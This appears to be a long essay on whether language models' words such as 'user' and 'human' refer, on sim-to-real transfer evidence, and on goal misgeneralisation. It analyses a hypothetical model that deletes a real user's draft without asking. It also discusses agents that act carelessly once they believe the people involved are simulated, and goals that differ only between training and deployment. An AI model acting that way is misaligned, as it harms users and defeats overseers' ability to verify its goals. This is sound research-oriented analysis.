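A defender of inherited reference could answer that people's word "water" already referred to H2O long before anyone trained a model, so the model would only have to inherit that reference. Ostertag replies that, on Kripke's account, a speaker inherits a word's reference only if they intend to use the word for the same thing as the person they got it from. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers at all, but he doubts that either condition holds.

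### Training in place of an intention

Koch's paper *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that training can substitute for the intention. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, which makes his task harder.

Kripke's requirement rules out cases such as hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. Koch thinks that something must keep the borrower's use of a name in line with earlier uses. An intention does this in people, and training does it in a model, because a system that learns to predict text learns to use words as they are used in the text. People also don't need to renew the intention every time they speak, since a borrowed name keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently.

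Koch extends the argument beyond names to words for natural kinds, such as "tiger", and social kinds, such as "money". The argument should therefore cover "human" too.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects his description of training. The article compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in a set of philosophy books, where what the philosophers meant makes no difference. It argues that names in a model's output refer anyway, because the designers meant the system to give true answers. Similarly, an automatic message from a bank to "Samuel" can refer to a particular customer even though no employee had him in mind. The article bases part of its account of training on ChatGPT's answers, which are weak evidence. The comparison is also incomplete, because counting a word discards almost everything about how the philosophers used it, while a model retains much of that information.

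### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that the externalist argument works for a narrow class of words, such as names, but doubt that it extends much further. They ask what the history of "love" or "democracy" leads back to, and where "here" is when a model writes it. Their deeper objection is that people, rather than words, refer to things. In their view, a word is a kind of instruction to the mental systems people use to think and plan, and because models lack those systems, neither the models nor their words refer.

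This causes a practical problem, because people need to be able to say which parts of a model's biography of Peano are false. Baggio and Murphy suggest saying that the text is *about* Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, without saying that the model or its words refer to him.

The point about "love" could also apply to "harm". The case for inherited reference is probably weaker for "harm" than for "human", because it is harder to say what the history of "harm" leads back to.

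In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. For example, if Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she says that there is something in the boot, her intention determines whether she is speaking British or Canadian English.

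To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model breaks text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and learns which tokens tend to follow which. They add that it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the writer intended. That is true of the vector a model starts with, but the vectors it computes later depend on the rest of the sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work that found that in BERT, an early language model, these later vectors fell into separate clusters for different senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that any set of vectors, clustered or not, has many possible interpretations.

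They think a language model's outputs have "ersatz meaning", which is to say that the outputs seem meaningful because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. They accept that a photocopy of a book has real meaning, because the copier preserves what the author wrote, but they deny that a model preserves meaning in this way.

### Feedback and internal structure

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named the vector grounding problem in a 2023 paper. A language model computes with vectors derived from data about which words occur together, and the problem is how these vectors could be about anything in the world unless a person interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer draws on ideas like those behind teleosemantics. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose, using people's ratings of its answers. If people rate true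 answers above false ones, this training may give the model's internal states the function of tracking how things are.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions:

- Models have only syntax, the patterns in which words follow one another.
- They also capture relations of meaning between words, such as that a car is a vehicle, but their words don't refer.
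- Their words refer because their internal states match the structure of the world.
- Their words refer because they belong to chains of communication.
- Only chatbots' words refer, because chatbots have learned from people's feedback.

He places Mollo and Millière in the last group and defends a sixth position, that reference can come from both internal structure and outside history. He thinks structure better explains how colour words refer, and history how names do. As evidence for structure, he notes that researchers can match the vectors for words in two languages without a dictionary. This shows only that two representations match. He calls such a match weak reference, to distinguish it from reference to the world.

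He argues against the chatbot view by imagining a model so good that fine-tuning changes nothing. On this view, its words would refer only after fine-tuning, which he considers absurd. An externalist may disagree, because Oscar and his twin are also identical, yet their words refer to different things.

He also argues against relying on history alone. Two models learn from the same text, and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One associates slamming with doors, while the other associates Benny with doors. Their words have the same history, but the first model seems to understand the sentence better. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that words can refer without understanding.

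The argument from history is that people's words refer, that training text contains those words along with their history, and that the model's words therefore refer to the same things. The table shows which of these claims each critic disputes.

| Critic | Claim they reject or qualify | What they think matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A system can learn meaning from text alone | A connection between words and the world |
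| Ostertag | History by itself explains reference | Intentions, unless reference needs no deference |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Training connects a model to people's chains of communication | The designers' intentions |
| Baggio and Murphy | Words refer | Human thought, with "aboutness" for a model's text |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Words can have meaning without their producer's intentions | Intentions, with ersatz meaning for a model's text |
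| Mollo and Millière | Text prediction is generally enough | Functions that fine-tuning provides |
| Søgaard | History is the only source of reference | Internal structure as well as history |

### After practice in a simulated office

These papers mostly don't cover what happens when developers train a model further with simulated people. Suppose a model practises office jobs like those in *Cowork-Gym* with simulated users, and the training rewards finished work and penalises simulated harms, such as a client losing money because of a wrong invoice. The model's words "human" and "user" might still refer to real people, as they do in ordinary language, or they might come to refer to the characters in the exercises.

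The argument from history suggests that words keep their referents in simulated training. If the program that plays the user is itself a language model, it too learned its words from text that people wrote. When it writes "I'm the only human in the office today", the history of "human" still goes back to people, with the program as an extra step.

On Koch's account, whether a model keeps the ordinary use of words depends on what its training rewards. He says that text prediction keeps a model's use of words in line with people's, but that developers could instead train a system to use words differently. Rewards for completing tasks don't directly favour ordinary usage, but they probably favour it indirectly, because a model that misunderstood "send this to a human" would fail the task. If an office database used "human" as a label for a type of account, however, a model trained with it might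 learn a second, local use of the word, much as "Napoleon" could name both an emperor and an aardvark.

A word that a model inherits might also change its reference, as "Madagascar" did. Europeans had that name before they reached the island, and a model has the word "user" before it exchanges messages with any users, and its first exchanges may all be with simulated ones. But Europeans in general came to use "Madagascar" for the island, whereas the people who talk to a model after its release still use "user" in the ordinary way. If the reference of a model's words depends on the wider community's usage, a few months of practice with simulated users shouldn't change it. A change would be more likely if models communicated mainly with one another.

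Koch's adaptation of Evans's theory gives a less definite answer. He replaces the information in a speaker's mind with a model's data about which words occur together, and asks what that data comes from. Suppose "user" occurs a billion times in the original training text. The model then attempts each of *Cowork-Gym*'s roughly 64,900 environments eight times, with 20 uses of the word per attempt. That adds about 10.4 million uses, or around 1 per cent of the total, so real users remain by far the dominant source. But this training may influence how the model treats users in an office much more than its share of uses suggests, and Evans's theory doesn't specify whether the dominant source is the one with the most uses or the most influence.

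A shift in reference is easier on the chatbot view. If a model's words refer only because people responded to what it wrote, simulated users can't provide that connection. The words of a model that practised only with simulated users might refer to those users, or to nothing. The designers' intentions are a reason to think the words refer to real users, since developers presumably build the simulated office to prepare a model for real work. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the model's words never had referents, so practice can't change what they refer to.

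### Detectives in novels

Fiction provides a useful comparison. The sentence "The detective opened the safe" may appear in a novel without describing a real detective or safe, but "detective" still means what it means in a newspaper. Otherwise, readers couldn't follow the story. An invented name such as "Sherlock Holmes", however, refers to no real person, though some philosophers think it refers to a fictional character.

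In a simulated office, the name of an invented accountant is like "Sherlock Holmes" in that it refers to no real person. The word "accountant" still has its usual meaning, as "detective" does in the Holmes stories. The same is true of "harmed" if the exercise says that a mistake harmed the accountant, even though no one was actually harmed.

Baggio and Murphy compare a model that summarises physics papers with a character in a science-fiction novel who talks about electrons. Readers can assess the character's claims only within the world of the novel, where electrons may have properties that real ones lack. But the novel can give electrons unusual properties only if its word "electron" still means electron.

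Readers usually know that a novel is fiction, while a model trained in a simulated office may not recognise that the office is simulated. This difference doesn't seem to affect what the model's words mean. Someone who mistakes a detective novel for a memoir may form false beliefs about detectives, but still uses "detective" with its ordinary meaning.

Role play is closer to training because the participants practise a skill. In a first-aid class, a trainee bandages a volunteer wearing fake blood and says that the casualty is losing blood. The trainee can later use the word "casualty" and the same bandaging technique for someone who is really injured. It helps that the trainee already knew what "casualty" meant, and a language model likewise acquired its words before entering the simulated environment.

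### A new referent or a mistaken belief

Suppose a model is trained in a simulated office where nobody minds losing a draft, because the program restores every file before the next exercise. After release, the model deletes a real user's draft without asking. There are at least three ways to describe what went wrong.

- The word "user" has come to refer to simulated users.
- The word still refers to real users, but the model has acquired the false belief that they don't mind losing drafts (or a state that works like a belief).
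- Its beliefs about users are correct, but training has made it delete files anyway.

The deletion alone fits all three descriptions. If the model says "Users don't mind losing drafts", its statement is true on the first description and false on the second. If the model tells people that users hate losing their work and then deletes it, the third looks more likely, though a model's statements aren't always a reliable guide to what controls its actions.

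Luke's case makes the second description more plausible than the first. Luke could be wrong about almost everything to do with Peano and still refer to him. Similarly, the word "user" could keep the referent it has in public language even if practice in simulated environments gave the model very inaccurate expectations of users. An instruction such as "Don't harm users" would then be about real users, but inheriting the word's referent wouldn't make the model good at recognising harm or motivated to prevent it.

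### Why test scores don't decide it

Conflicting theories about whether a model's words refer can be consistent with all the same benchmark scores. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a community whose language has the same syntax as English but completely different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and both would give the same outputs. An externalist could say that the two models' words refer to different things, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that both models' outputs are meaningless, and no test of the outputs could show which is right.

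Low scores don't settle the matter either. Luke would do badly in a quiz about Peano, but he could still refer to him.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about how people's words refer, then it doesn't follow that models' words can't refer just because models learn only from strings. Showing that models' words do refer would require a further argument that a model can join a chain of communication, and the disagreement over intentions is mainly about whether it can.

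Experiments can still test some of the premises. The BERT clusters weaken the claim that models don't separate the senses of a word, and matches between the vectors of different systems support Søgaard's claim about internal structure. Koch's account depends on continuity of use, so experiments could also test whether practice in a simulated office changes how a model uses "human" in ordinary conversation.

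## Transfer measurements: detectors, robots and simulated users

Engineers measure transfer by the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in reality. If the warehouse robot stops for 99 per cent of simulated pedestrians and 90 per cent of real workers, the gap is 9 percentage points.

In an early measurement of transfer, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on simulated images to locate a simple shape, such as a cone or cube, on a table. Its error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images and about 1.5 centimetres on real ones. The paper uses the term "reality gap" for the causes of such losses in accuracy, including slack in the gears, wear, materials that bend, and camera noise that a simulator doesn't reproduce.

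### Three ways to narrow the gap

System identification means tuning the simulator until it matches the physical machine. An engineer might tell the warehouse robot to brake, measure how far it rolls, and adjust the simulated friction until the simulated robot rolls the same distance. Tobin and colleagues describe this as slow and error-prone, and even careful tuning leaves some physical effects out of the simulation.

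Domain randomisation means varying the simulator so widely that the real world falls within the range the network has seen. For every training image, Tobin and colleagues' program chose new values for:

- the position of the objects, and the number and shape of irrelevant ones
- the colours and patterns on every surface
- the number, position and direction of the lights
- the camera's position, angle and field of view

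The surfaces had random colours, gradients or checks, so the scenes looked nothing like a real table. The researchers then left out one kind of variation at a time. When they left out irrelevant objects during training, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

Engineers often combine the two methods. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that they usually build a simulator close to the real setting, calibrate it, and then randomise its parameters around the calibrated values.

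*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) compares several ways to train a detector to recognise 30 kinds of industrial parts. Increasing the number of synthetic images from 5,000 to 50,000 lowered the score on real photographs from 0.15 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomised images and a larger network brought it to 0.61. Fine-tuning, which continued the training on 50 labelled real photographs, raised it to 0.74.

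### A limit on the real error

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that a classifier's error in a new setting can't exceed the sum of three terms. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the theorem in a form that, for a move out of simulation, amounts to this:

real error ≤ simulated error + ½*d* + λ

The divergence *d* measures how different the inputs are in the two worlds. It is twice the largest change between the worlds in how often any two of the available classifiers disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two worlds that any single classifier can achieve.

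The proof compares the trained classifier with the ideal one, meaning the one that achieves λ. In reality, the trained classifier is wrong only where the ideal one is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in reality at most ½*d* more often than in simulation, and in simulation they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the warehouse robot sorts laser scans into three kinds and labels each kind "person" or "no person". The table shows how many of every 100 scans are of each kind.

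| Scan | Simulator | Warehouse | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow moving shapes | 40 | 36 | Person, except for one trolley in the warehouse |
| Flat surface | 58 | 54 | No person |
| One narrow shape that stays still | 2 | 10 | No person |

The trained classifier wrongly labels posts as people, but the simulator has few posts, so its error there is only 2 per cent. The simulator and the warehouse differ most in their number of posts, so ½*d* is 8 per cent. The ideal classifier labels only the moving pairs as people, which is always right in the simulator and wrong once in the warehouse, so λ is 1 per cent. The trained classifier's error in the warehouse is therefore at most 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 per cent. Here it is exactly 11 per cent, because the classifier mislabels ten posts and a trolley, but the bound is usually looser.

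Now suppose the robot has to recognise harm. In the simulator, "harm" means that a figure's health counter falls, which happens whenever, and only when, the figure and the robot touch. In the warehouse, it means that someone is injured. The same events are equally common in both settings.

| Event | Per 100 | Counter falls | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard collision | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Light contact | 30 | Yes | No |
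| Load slips onto someone's foot | 20 | No | Yes |
| Nothing happens | 40 | No | No |

The inputs don't differ, so *d* is zero. But the correct labels for light contacts and slipping loads are reversed, so any classifier must get each of them wrong in one world or the other. This makes λ 50 per cent (30 + 20). For a classifier that is perfect in the simulator, the bound guarantees only a real-world error rate of at most 50 per cent, which is no better than random guessing.

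By the definition of λ, no classifier's two errors can add up to less than 50 per cent, so one that is perfect in the simulator must be wrong about at least half of the real events. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) makes the general point that when this joint error is too large, a classifier trained in the first setting can never be approximately correct in the second. The engineers would have to change what makes the counter fall, because better graphics would not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence between the two settings can be insufficient when no classifier does well in both.

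λ is also hard to find out. According to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), it is usually intractable to compute, and the paper proves another bound that replaces it with the distance between the two ways of labelling. In the harm example that distance is again 50 per cent. To estimate either quantity, somebody has to decide which real events count as harm.

### Detectors trained on rendered images

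Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016), in *Driving in the Matrix*, trained three car detectors on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They used the game's own data to help draw a box around each car automatically instead of by hand. They trained a fourth detector on 2,975 real photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, then tested all four on 7,481 photographs from KITTI, a different set of real street scenes.

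| Training images | Easy cars | Hard cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the game | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 from the game | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 200,000 from the game | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 2,975 real photographs | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Detectors trained on game images scored higher than those trained on real images, but only when there were about 17 times as many game images. Every network also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, so none had learned from the game alone. This matters for any causal theory of reference, because the detectors had an earlier connection to real things. Tobin and colleagues had expected such pretraining to be essential, but with enough simulated images, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well, although the objects in that study were simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

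More recent work includes simulated people. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trains detectors for roadside laser scanners on simulated copies of streets. It builds each person from capsules and ellipsoids, between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall and in mid-stride, with about as many laser points as a real pedestrian would have at the same distance. On real recordings, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections fell on bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs, parked bikes and similar clutter, which the simulated streets didn't contain. The researchers then added eight kinds of clutter to the simulation. The detector's errors resemble the robot's mistake about posts, and the lack of clutter in the original simulation caused them at least as much as the crude simulated bodies did.

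One of the same project's real datasets labels cyclists and other riders as pedestrians, so the researchers fine-tuned a detector on simulated riders. A detector that followed a different convention could be marked wrong on a cyclist even when the scan was perfectly clear, and this kind of disagreement over labels raises λ.

A network can also learn a cue that exists only in simulation. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, a 2025 paper on laser-based detection for driving, the researchers simulated the strength of each returning laser pulse. Including this information improved detection on synthetic data more than anything else did, but made it worse on real data. The researchers infer that the network had learned a pattern in the simulated values that real ones don't follow.

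A simulated person can also be accurate in some respects but not others. *BodyBridge* (2026), which turns simulated road users into realistic images, notes that the original simulator images have exactly the right poses but look very different from KITTI's photographs. *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers detecting people from drones, reports that poorly handled synthetic images can make a detector worse. It attributes this to differences between synthetic and real images in lighting, weather, viewpoint and resolution. A review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), adds differences in sensor, background and scene composition.

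### Robots

Tobin and colleagues used their detectors to guide a robot arm, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. Two years later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) described how OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation and had it solve a real cube. They used automatic domain randomisation, which generates increasingly hard variations of the simulation as training goes on.

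Some of their networks had a memory and showed signs of adapting to their surroundings during use. This makes the earlier contrast between a frozen robot and a learning one less sharp, because a network with frozen weights and a memory could still learn something about a particular warehouse, at least until someone resets it.

A policy, the part of a system that chooses its actions, can now be trained in simulation and work in much less controlled settings. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that learned only in simulation and opens various real doors using an ordinary colour camera. It finished up to 31.7 per cent faster than people operating the same robot remotely.

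*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested whether simulation can at least show which policy is better. It ran five policies on 45 tasks in simulation and on the same layouts with a real arm, and the policies ranked the same in both. However, the top two succeeded 29 and 24 times on the real arm, a difference that could easily be chance.

Fewer studies test robots with human partners. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to fetch a bottle that its partner had put down. It succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated trials and 7 of 10 real trials with a human partner, but these are too few trials to measure the gap precisely. In simulation, the partner was another humanoid robot. If the policy represents its partner at all, it learned that representation from simulated robots and then had to apply it to a human. It may have no such representation, since it only needs to find the bottle.

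In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested robots that touch people. They trained each policy on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different human bodies, then tried the policies on 12 volunteers without further training. For the bathing task, the robot wiped 15 Velcro squares off a person's back and legs. For the scratching task, it had to touch five markers along a forearm.

| Task | Targets reached in simulation | Targets reached on real people |
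|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moves once | 92% | 63% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. A simulated target counted if the tool came within 2 centimetres of it, while a real one required contact or removal. The simulated arm also moved only 2 or 3 centimetres, whereas the volunteers chose how far to move theirs. Some of the gap may therefore come from the real test being harder. Wang and colleagues also point to the training, in which the simulated people never moved and their flesh didn't give way under pressure.

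*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a robot that helps people stand up. In a first test of the simulation-trained policy on a manikin, the robot's arms moved up towards the manikin's armpits but didn't reliably get high enough. After fine-tuning on five real demonstrations, totalling 6 minutes and 26 seconds, the robot helped a human participant stand. This is encouraging, but the paper calls it initial evidence.

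### Language agents and simulated users

A language agent's environment includes the user, whose replies depend on what the agent writes. In simulation, developers usually generate these replies by prompting another language model to play a customer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests for a shop or an airline, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers compared 451 people with 31 simulators, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

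The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent for people. A simulator might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would only ask for help with a return. Simulators were also less likely to accuse the agent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise finds that simulated users write more, disclose more and are more easily satisfied.

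(The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing a part, since they followed instructions about purchases they hadn't made. Someone who had really lost money might have been harder to please.)

A small average gap can hide larger errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, chosen so that an agent's success rates with a simulated user were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The agent averaged 50 per cent with the simulated user and 45.2 per cent with participants in the United States, a gap of 4.8 points. But on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people, and on those with a simulated rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with only 39 per cent. Some of these differences would appear even with a perfect simulator, because each task's simulated rate came from only five runs,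 and an agent that fails a task five times through bad luck tends to do better on it later.

The gap also varied between groups of speakers. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator was less accurate for the second group.

These studies test finished agents. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model as assistants, using a different user simulator for each and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply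 at each turn.

| Simulator used in training | Score with that simulator, before and after training | Real people's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants improved by 20 points or more in simulation, but only the second was noticeably better with people. This is probably the clearest result on transfer from simulated people, because the two training runs differed only in the simulator. It comes from a small model and writing tasks, so the effect may differ elsewhere. In a separate automatic test, the choice of simulator made no significant difference to mathematics or coding, where the user's manner matters less.

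Training with a more difficult simulated user does not always make agents more robust. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who leave out information. In one comparison, these agents' performance fell less than that of others when a user became less forthcoming, but only because it had started lower with an ideal user. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a simulator trained on human conversations raised agents' average score from 26.1 to 29.5 with nine unfamiliar users. All nine were language models, so the result shows transfer between simulators but doesn't establish whether it extends to people.

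τ-bench's success labels can also differ from people's judgements. People rated as successful 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33 per cent of those it scored as successes. More realistic simulated customers would not change how τ-bench scores conversations, so an agent trained on those scores would still learn a notion of success that often conflicts with the customer's, as the health counter conflicts with injury.

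### Which differences matter

Simulated people differ from real ones in many ways, and most of the studies change several of these at once. The table separates the differences that researchers have linked to a drop in performance from those they only suspect of causing one.

| Difference | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No clutter around simulated people | False detections on bollards and bins | Good: *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* locates the errors |
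| Unrealistic strength of laser returns | Worse detection on real data | Good: *Synth It Like KITTI* compares results with and without it |
| Users who behave like a role-playing model | No gain with real people | Good for the simulator as a whole, but no single trait isolated |
| People who keep still | Fewer targets reached when a real arm moves | Moderate: the movements also differed in size |
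| Bodies that don't deform | Possibly missed contact | Suspected by Wang and colleagues, not tested |

A crude simulation can be enough if it accurately reproduces the features the system uses. The two discs of Vaglio and colleagues would be useless for training a system that relies on a camera, but they worked for one that uses a laser at ankle height. A more sophisticated simulation does not always help. Suh and colleagues found that a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, whereas a larger model fine-tuned on real messages did. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

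Some differences between simulated and real users can shrink, however. *OdysSim* (2026) reports a simulator that scores 93.2 for how closely its reactions match people's, compared with 93.5 for people themselves. This is one of several measures, and an agent trained with the simulator might still struggle with real customers for other reasons.

### What success and failure say about reference

The detector in *Fixing the Twin* responded to both bollards and real pedestrians, though neither had appeared in the simulated streets. The researchers counted the responses to bollards as errors and the responses to pedestrians as successes because they wanted a pedestrian detector. The disjunction problem in theories of content also requires deciding which responses are errors, but in a transfer test, whoever labels the test data decides this in advance.

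In the warehouse example, the robot's error rate on real scans depends on how the scans are labelled. If its state means "person", the error rate is 11 per cent. If the state means "simulated pedestrian", the correct answer to every real scan is no, so the robot is wrong about all 36 moving pairs and all 10 posts, an error rate of 46 per cent. The robot's weights and outputs are the same in both cases. Successful transfer therefore fits both readings of the state, as the robot's successful stops did.

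Most failures also don't show what a robot's concepts refer to. A robot that misses a moving forearm may have a concept of a person but aim poorly. Knowing that five demonstrations fixed a problem doesn't help either, since they could have improved the robot's movements, its triggers or what its state refers to.

A failure would be more informative if it depended on whether the person is simulated. Suppose a robot's camera gives it equally clear views of a real worker and a simulated one with the same shape and movements, and its person-state responds only to the simulated one. That would be some evidence that the state is about simulated people. But the robot might have learned to respond to a quirk of the graphics, as the laser detector did with a pattern in the simulated pulses. The engineers could test this by removing the quirk from the simulated worker or adding it to the real one.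 If the state followed the quirk, they would know what triggers it, but what it refers to would still be an open question. The evidence would be stronger if the state responded only to simulated people, regardless of which clues showed that they were simulated.

The opposite result would favour the view that the agent's word "customer" refers to real people. A language agent might say that a customer has lost money, learn that the customer was a program, and retract the statement because there was no customer. It would be treating its earlier use of the word as a mistake, like Putnam's speaker who finds that the glass of "water" holds gin. This test can't be used on a warehouse controller, which can't retract anything. If the agent merely became careless once it knew that the customer was simulated, that would be weaker evidence, because it might still count the program as a customer and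 have learned to protect only some customers.

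## Training experiments: what systems learn to pursue

If an agent becomes careless once it learns that its customer is a program, its goal may cover only some customers, even if it scored highly in training.

### Two goals with the same score

The warehouse robot might have any of the three goals below. Each is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens.

| Goal | Robot hits a simulated pedestrian | Robot hits a real worker |
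|---|---|---|
| Protect people, simulated or real | −50 | −50 |
| Protect simulated people | −50 | 0 |
| Protect real people only | 0 | −50 |

An engineer who watches the robot in the simulator can try to infer its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Bayes' rule. If τ is a record of what the agent did and *R* is a possible reward function, then

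P(*R* | τ) ∝ P(τ | *R*) × P(*R*)

The prior, P(*R*), is how probable the goal seemed before the engineer watched. The likelihood, P(τ | *R*), is the probability that a robot with this goal would have behaved as it did. Multiplying them gives the posterior, up to a constant that is the same for every goal. The constant cancels when the engineer compares two goals:

P(*R*₁ | τ) / P(*R*₂ | τ) = [P(τ | *R*₁) / P(τ | *R*₂)] × [P(*R*₁) / P(*R*₂)]

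Let *R*₁ be "protect people, simulated or real" and *R*₂ be "protect simulated people". The simulator contains no real people, so the two functions assign the same value to everything that can happen there. A robot would behave in the same ways with the same probabilities under either goal, so the fraction in the first bracket is 1. An engineer who initially thinks *R*₁ is three times as probable as *R*₂ should still think so after a million simulated encounters.

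A single real encounter would be more informative. Suppose the robot brakes for a worker, which it would do with probability 0.99 under *R*₁ and 0.10 under *R*₂. The odds in favour of *R*₁ then rise from 3:1 to 29.7:1.

The third goal, protecting only real people, is different because a robot that had this goal and knew it was in a simulator would have no reason to avoid the simulated pedestrians. If the robot knows it is in a simulator, avoiding them is therefore evidence against the goal. But if it mistakes them for real people, it would avoid them even if it had the goal, so its behaviour doesn't count against it. What we can infer about an agent's goal from its behaviour therefore depends on where the agent thinks it is.

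The training algorithm uses only the score, so, like the engineer, it cannot distinguish between goals that score equally well in training. Which goal a network learns then depends on its inductive bias, meaning what is easiest for that network and algorithm to learn. This is fairly reassuring for the warehouse controller, because nothing in its training required it to distinguish simulated people from real ones. It is less reassuring for a language model, which has already learned that distinction from text.

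### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues used it in what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same score.

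The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct all along, because it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

Varying the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result, and varying it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Small changes worked less well when Langosco's group trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

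In another of their mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had fit the training reward equally well, so the preference for colour over shape presumably came from the agent's inductive bias, which acts as the prior in the formula.

A trained system may also have more than one goal. In CoinRun, one part of the agent chose its actions and another part, the critic, estimated how many points the agent would get. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the character walked through it in all 114 attempts. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to go right.

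The remedy in CoinRun was to add levels in which the two goals earned different scores. Engineers can do this for many pairs of goals in a simulator. For example, adding mannequins, with no penalty for hitting them, would separate "avoid people" from "avoid things shaped like people". But every figure in the program is simulated, so no variety of figures can separate "protect people" from "protect simulated people". Separating those two goals would take some training or selection with real people, which engineers use simulators to avoid.

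*CoinRun* (2023) reports some success in getting an agent to go for the coin without further rewards. The agent first learned in levels with the coin on the right, then kept learning in the test levels, where it received no information about reward. An agent can learn from unrewarded experience that two things it had always encountered together are separate, but not which of them its designers wanted, so something in the method other than the reward must have favoured the coin.

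### When the world model changes

The CoinRun agent faced a new arrangement of familiar things. An agent with a more elaborate model of the world might discover that the things in its model don't exist, or aren't what it thought. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis if the agent's goal refers to those things. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces its model, the new one may not include atoms, in which case the agent can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal.

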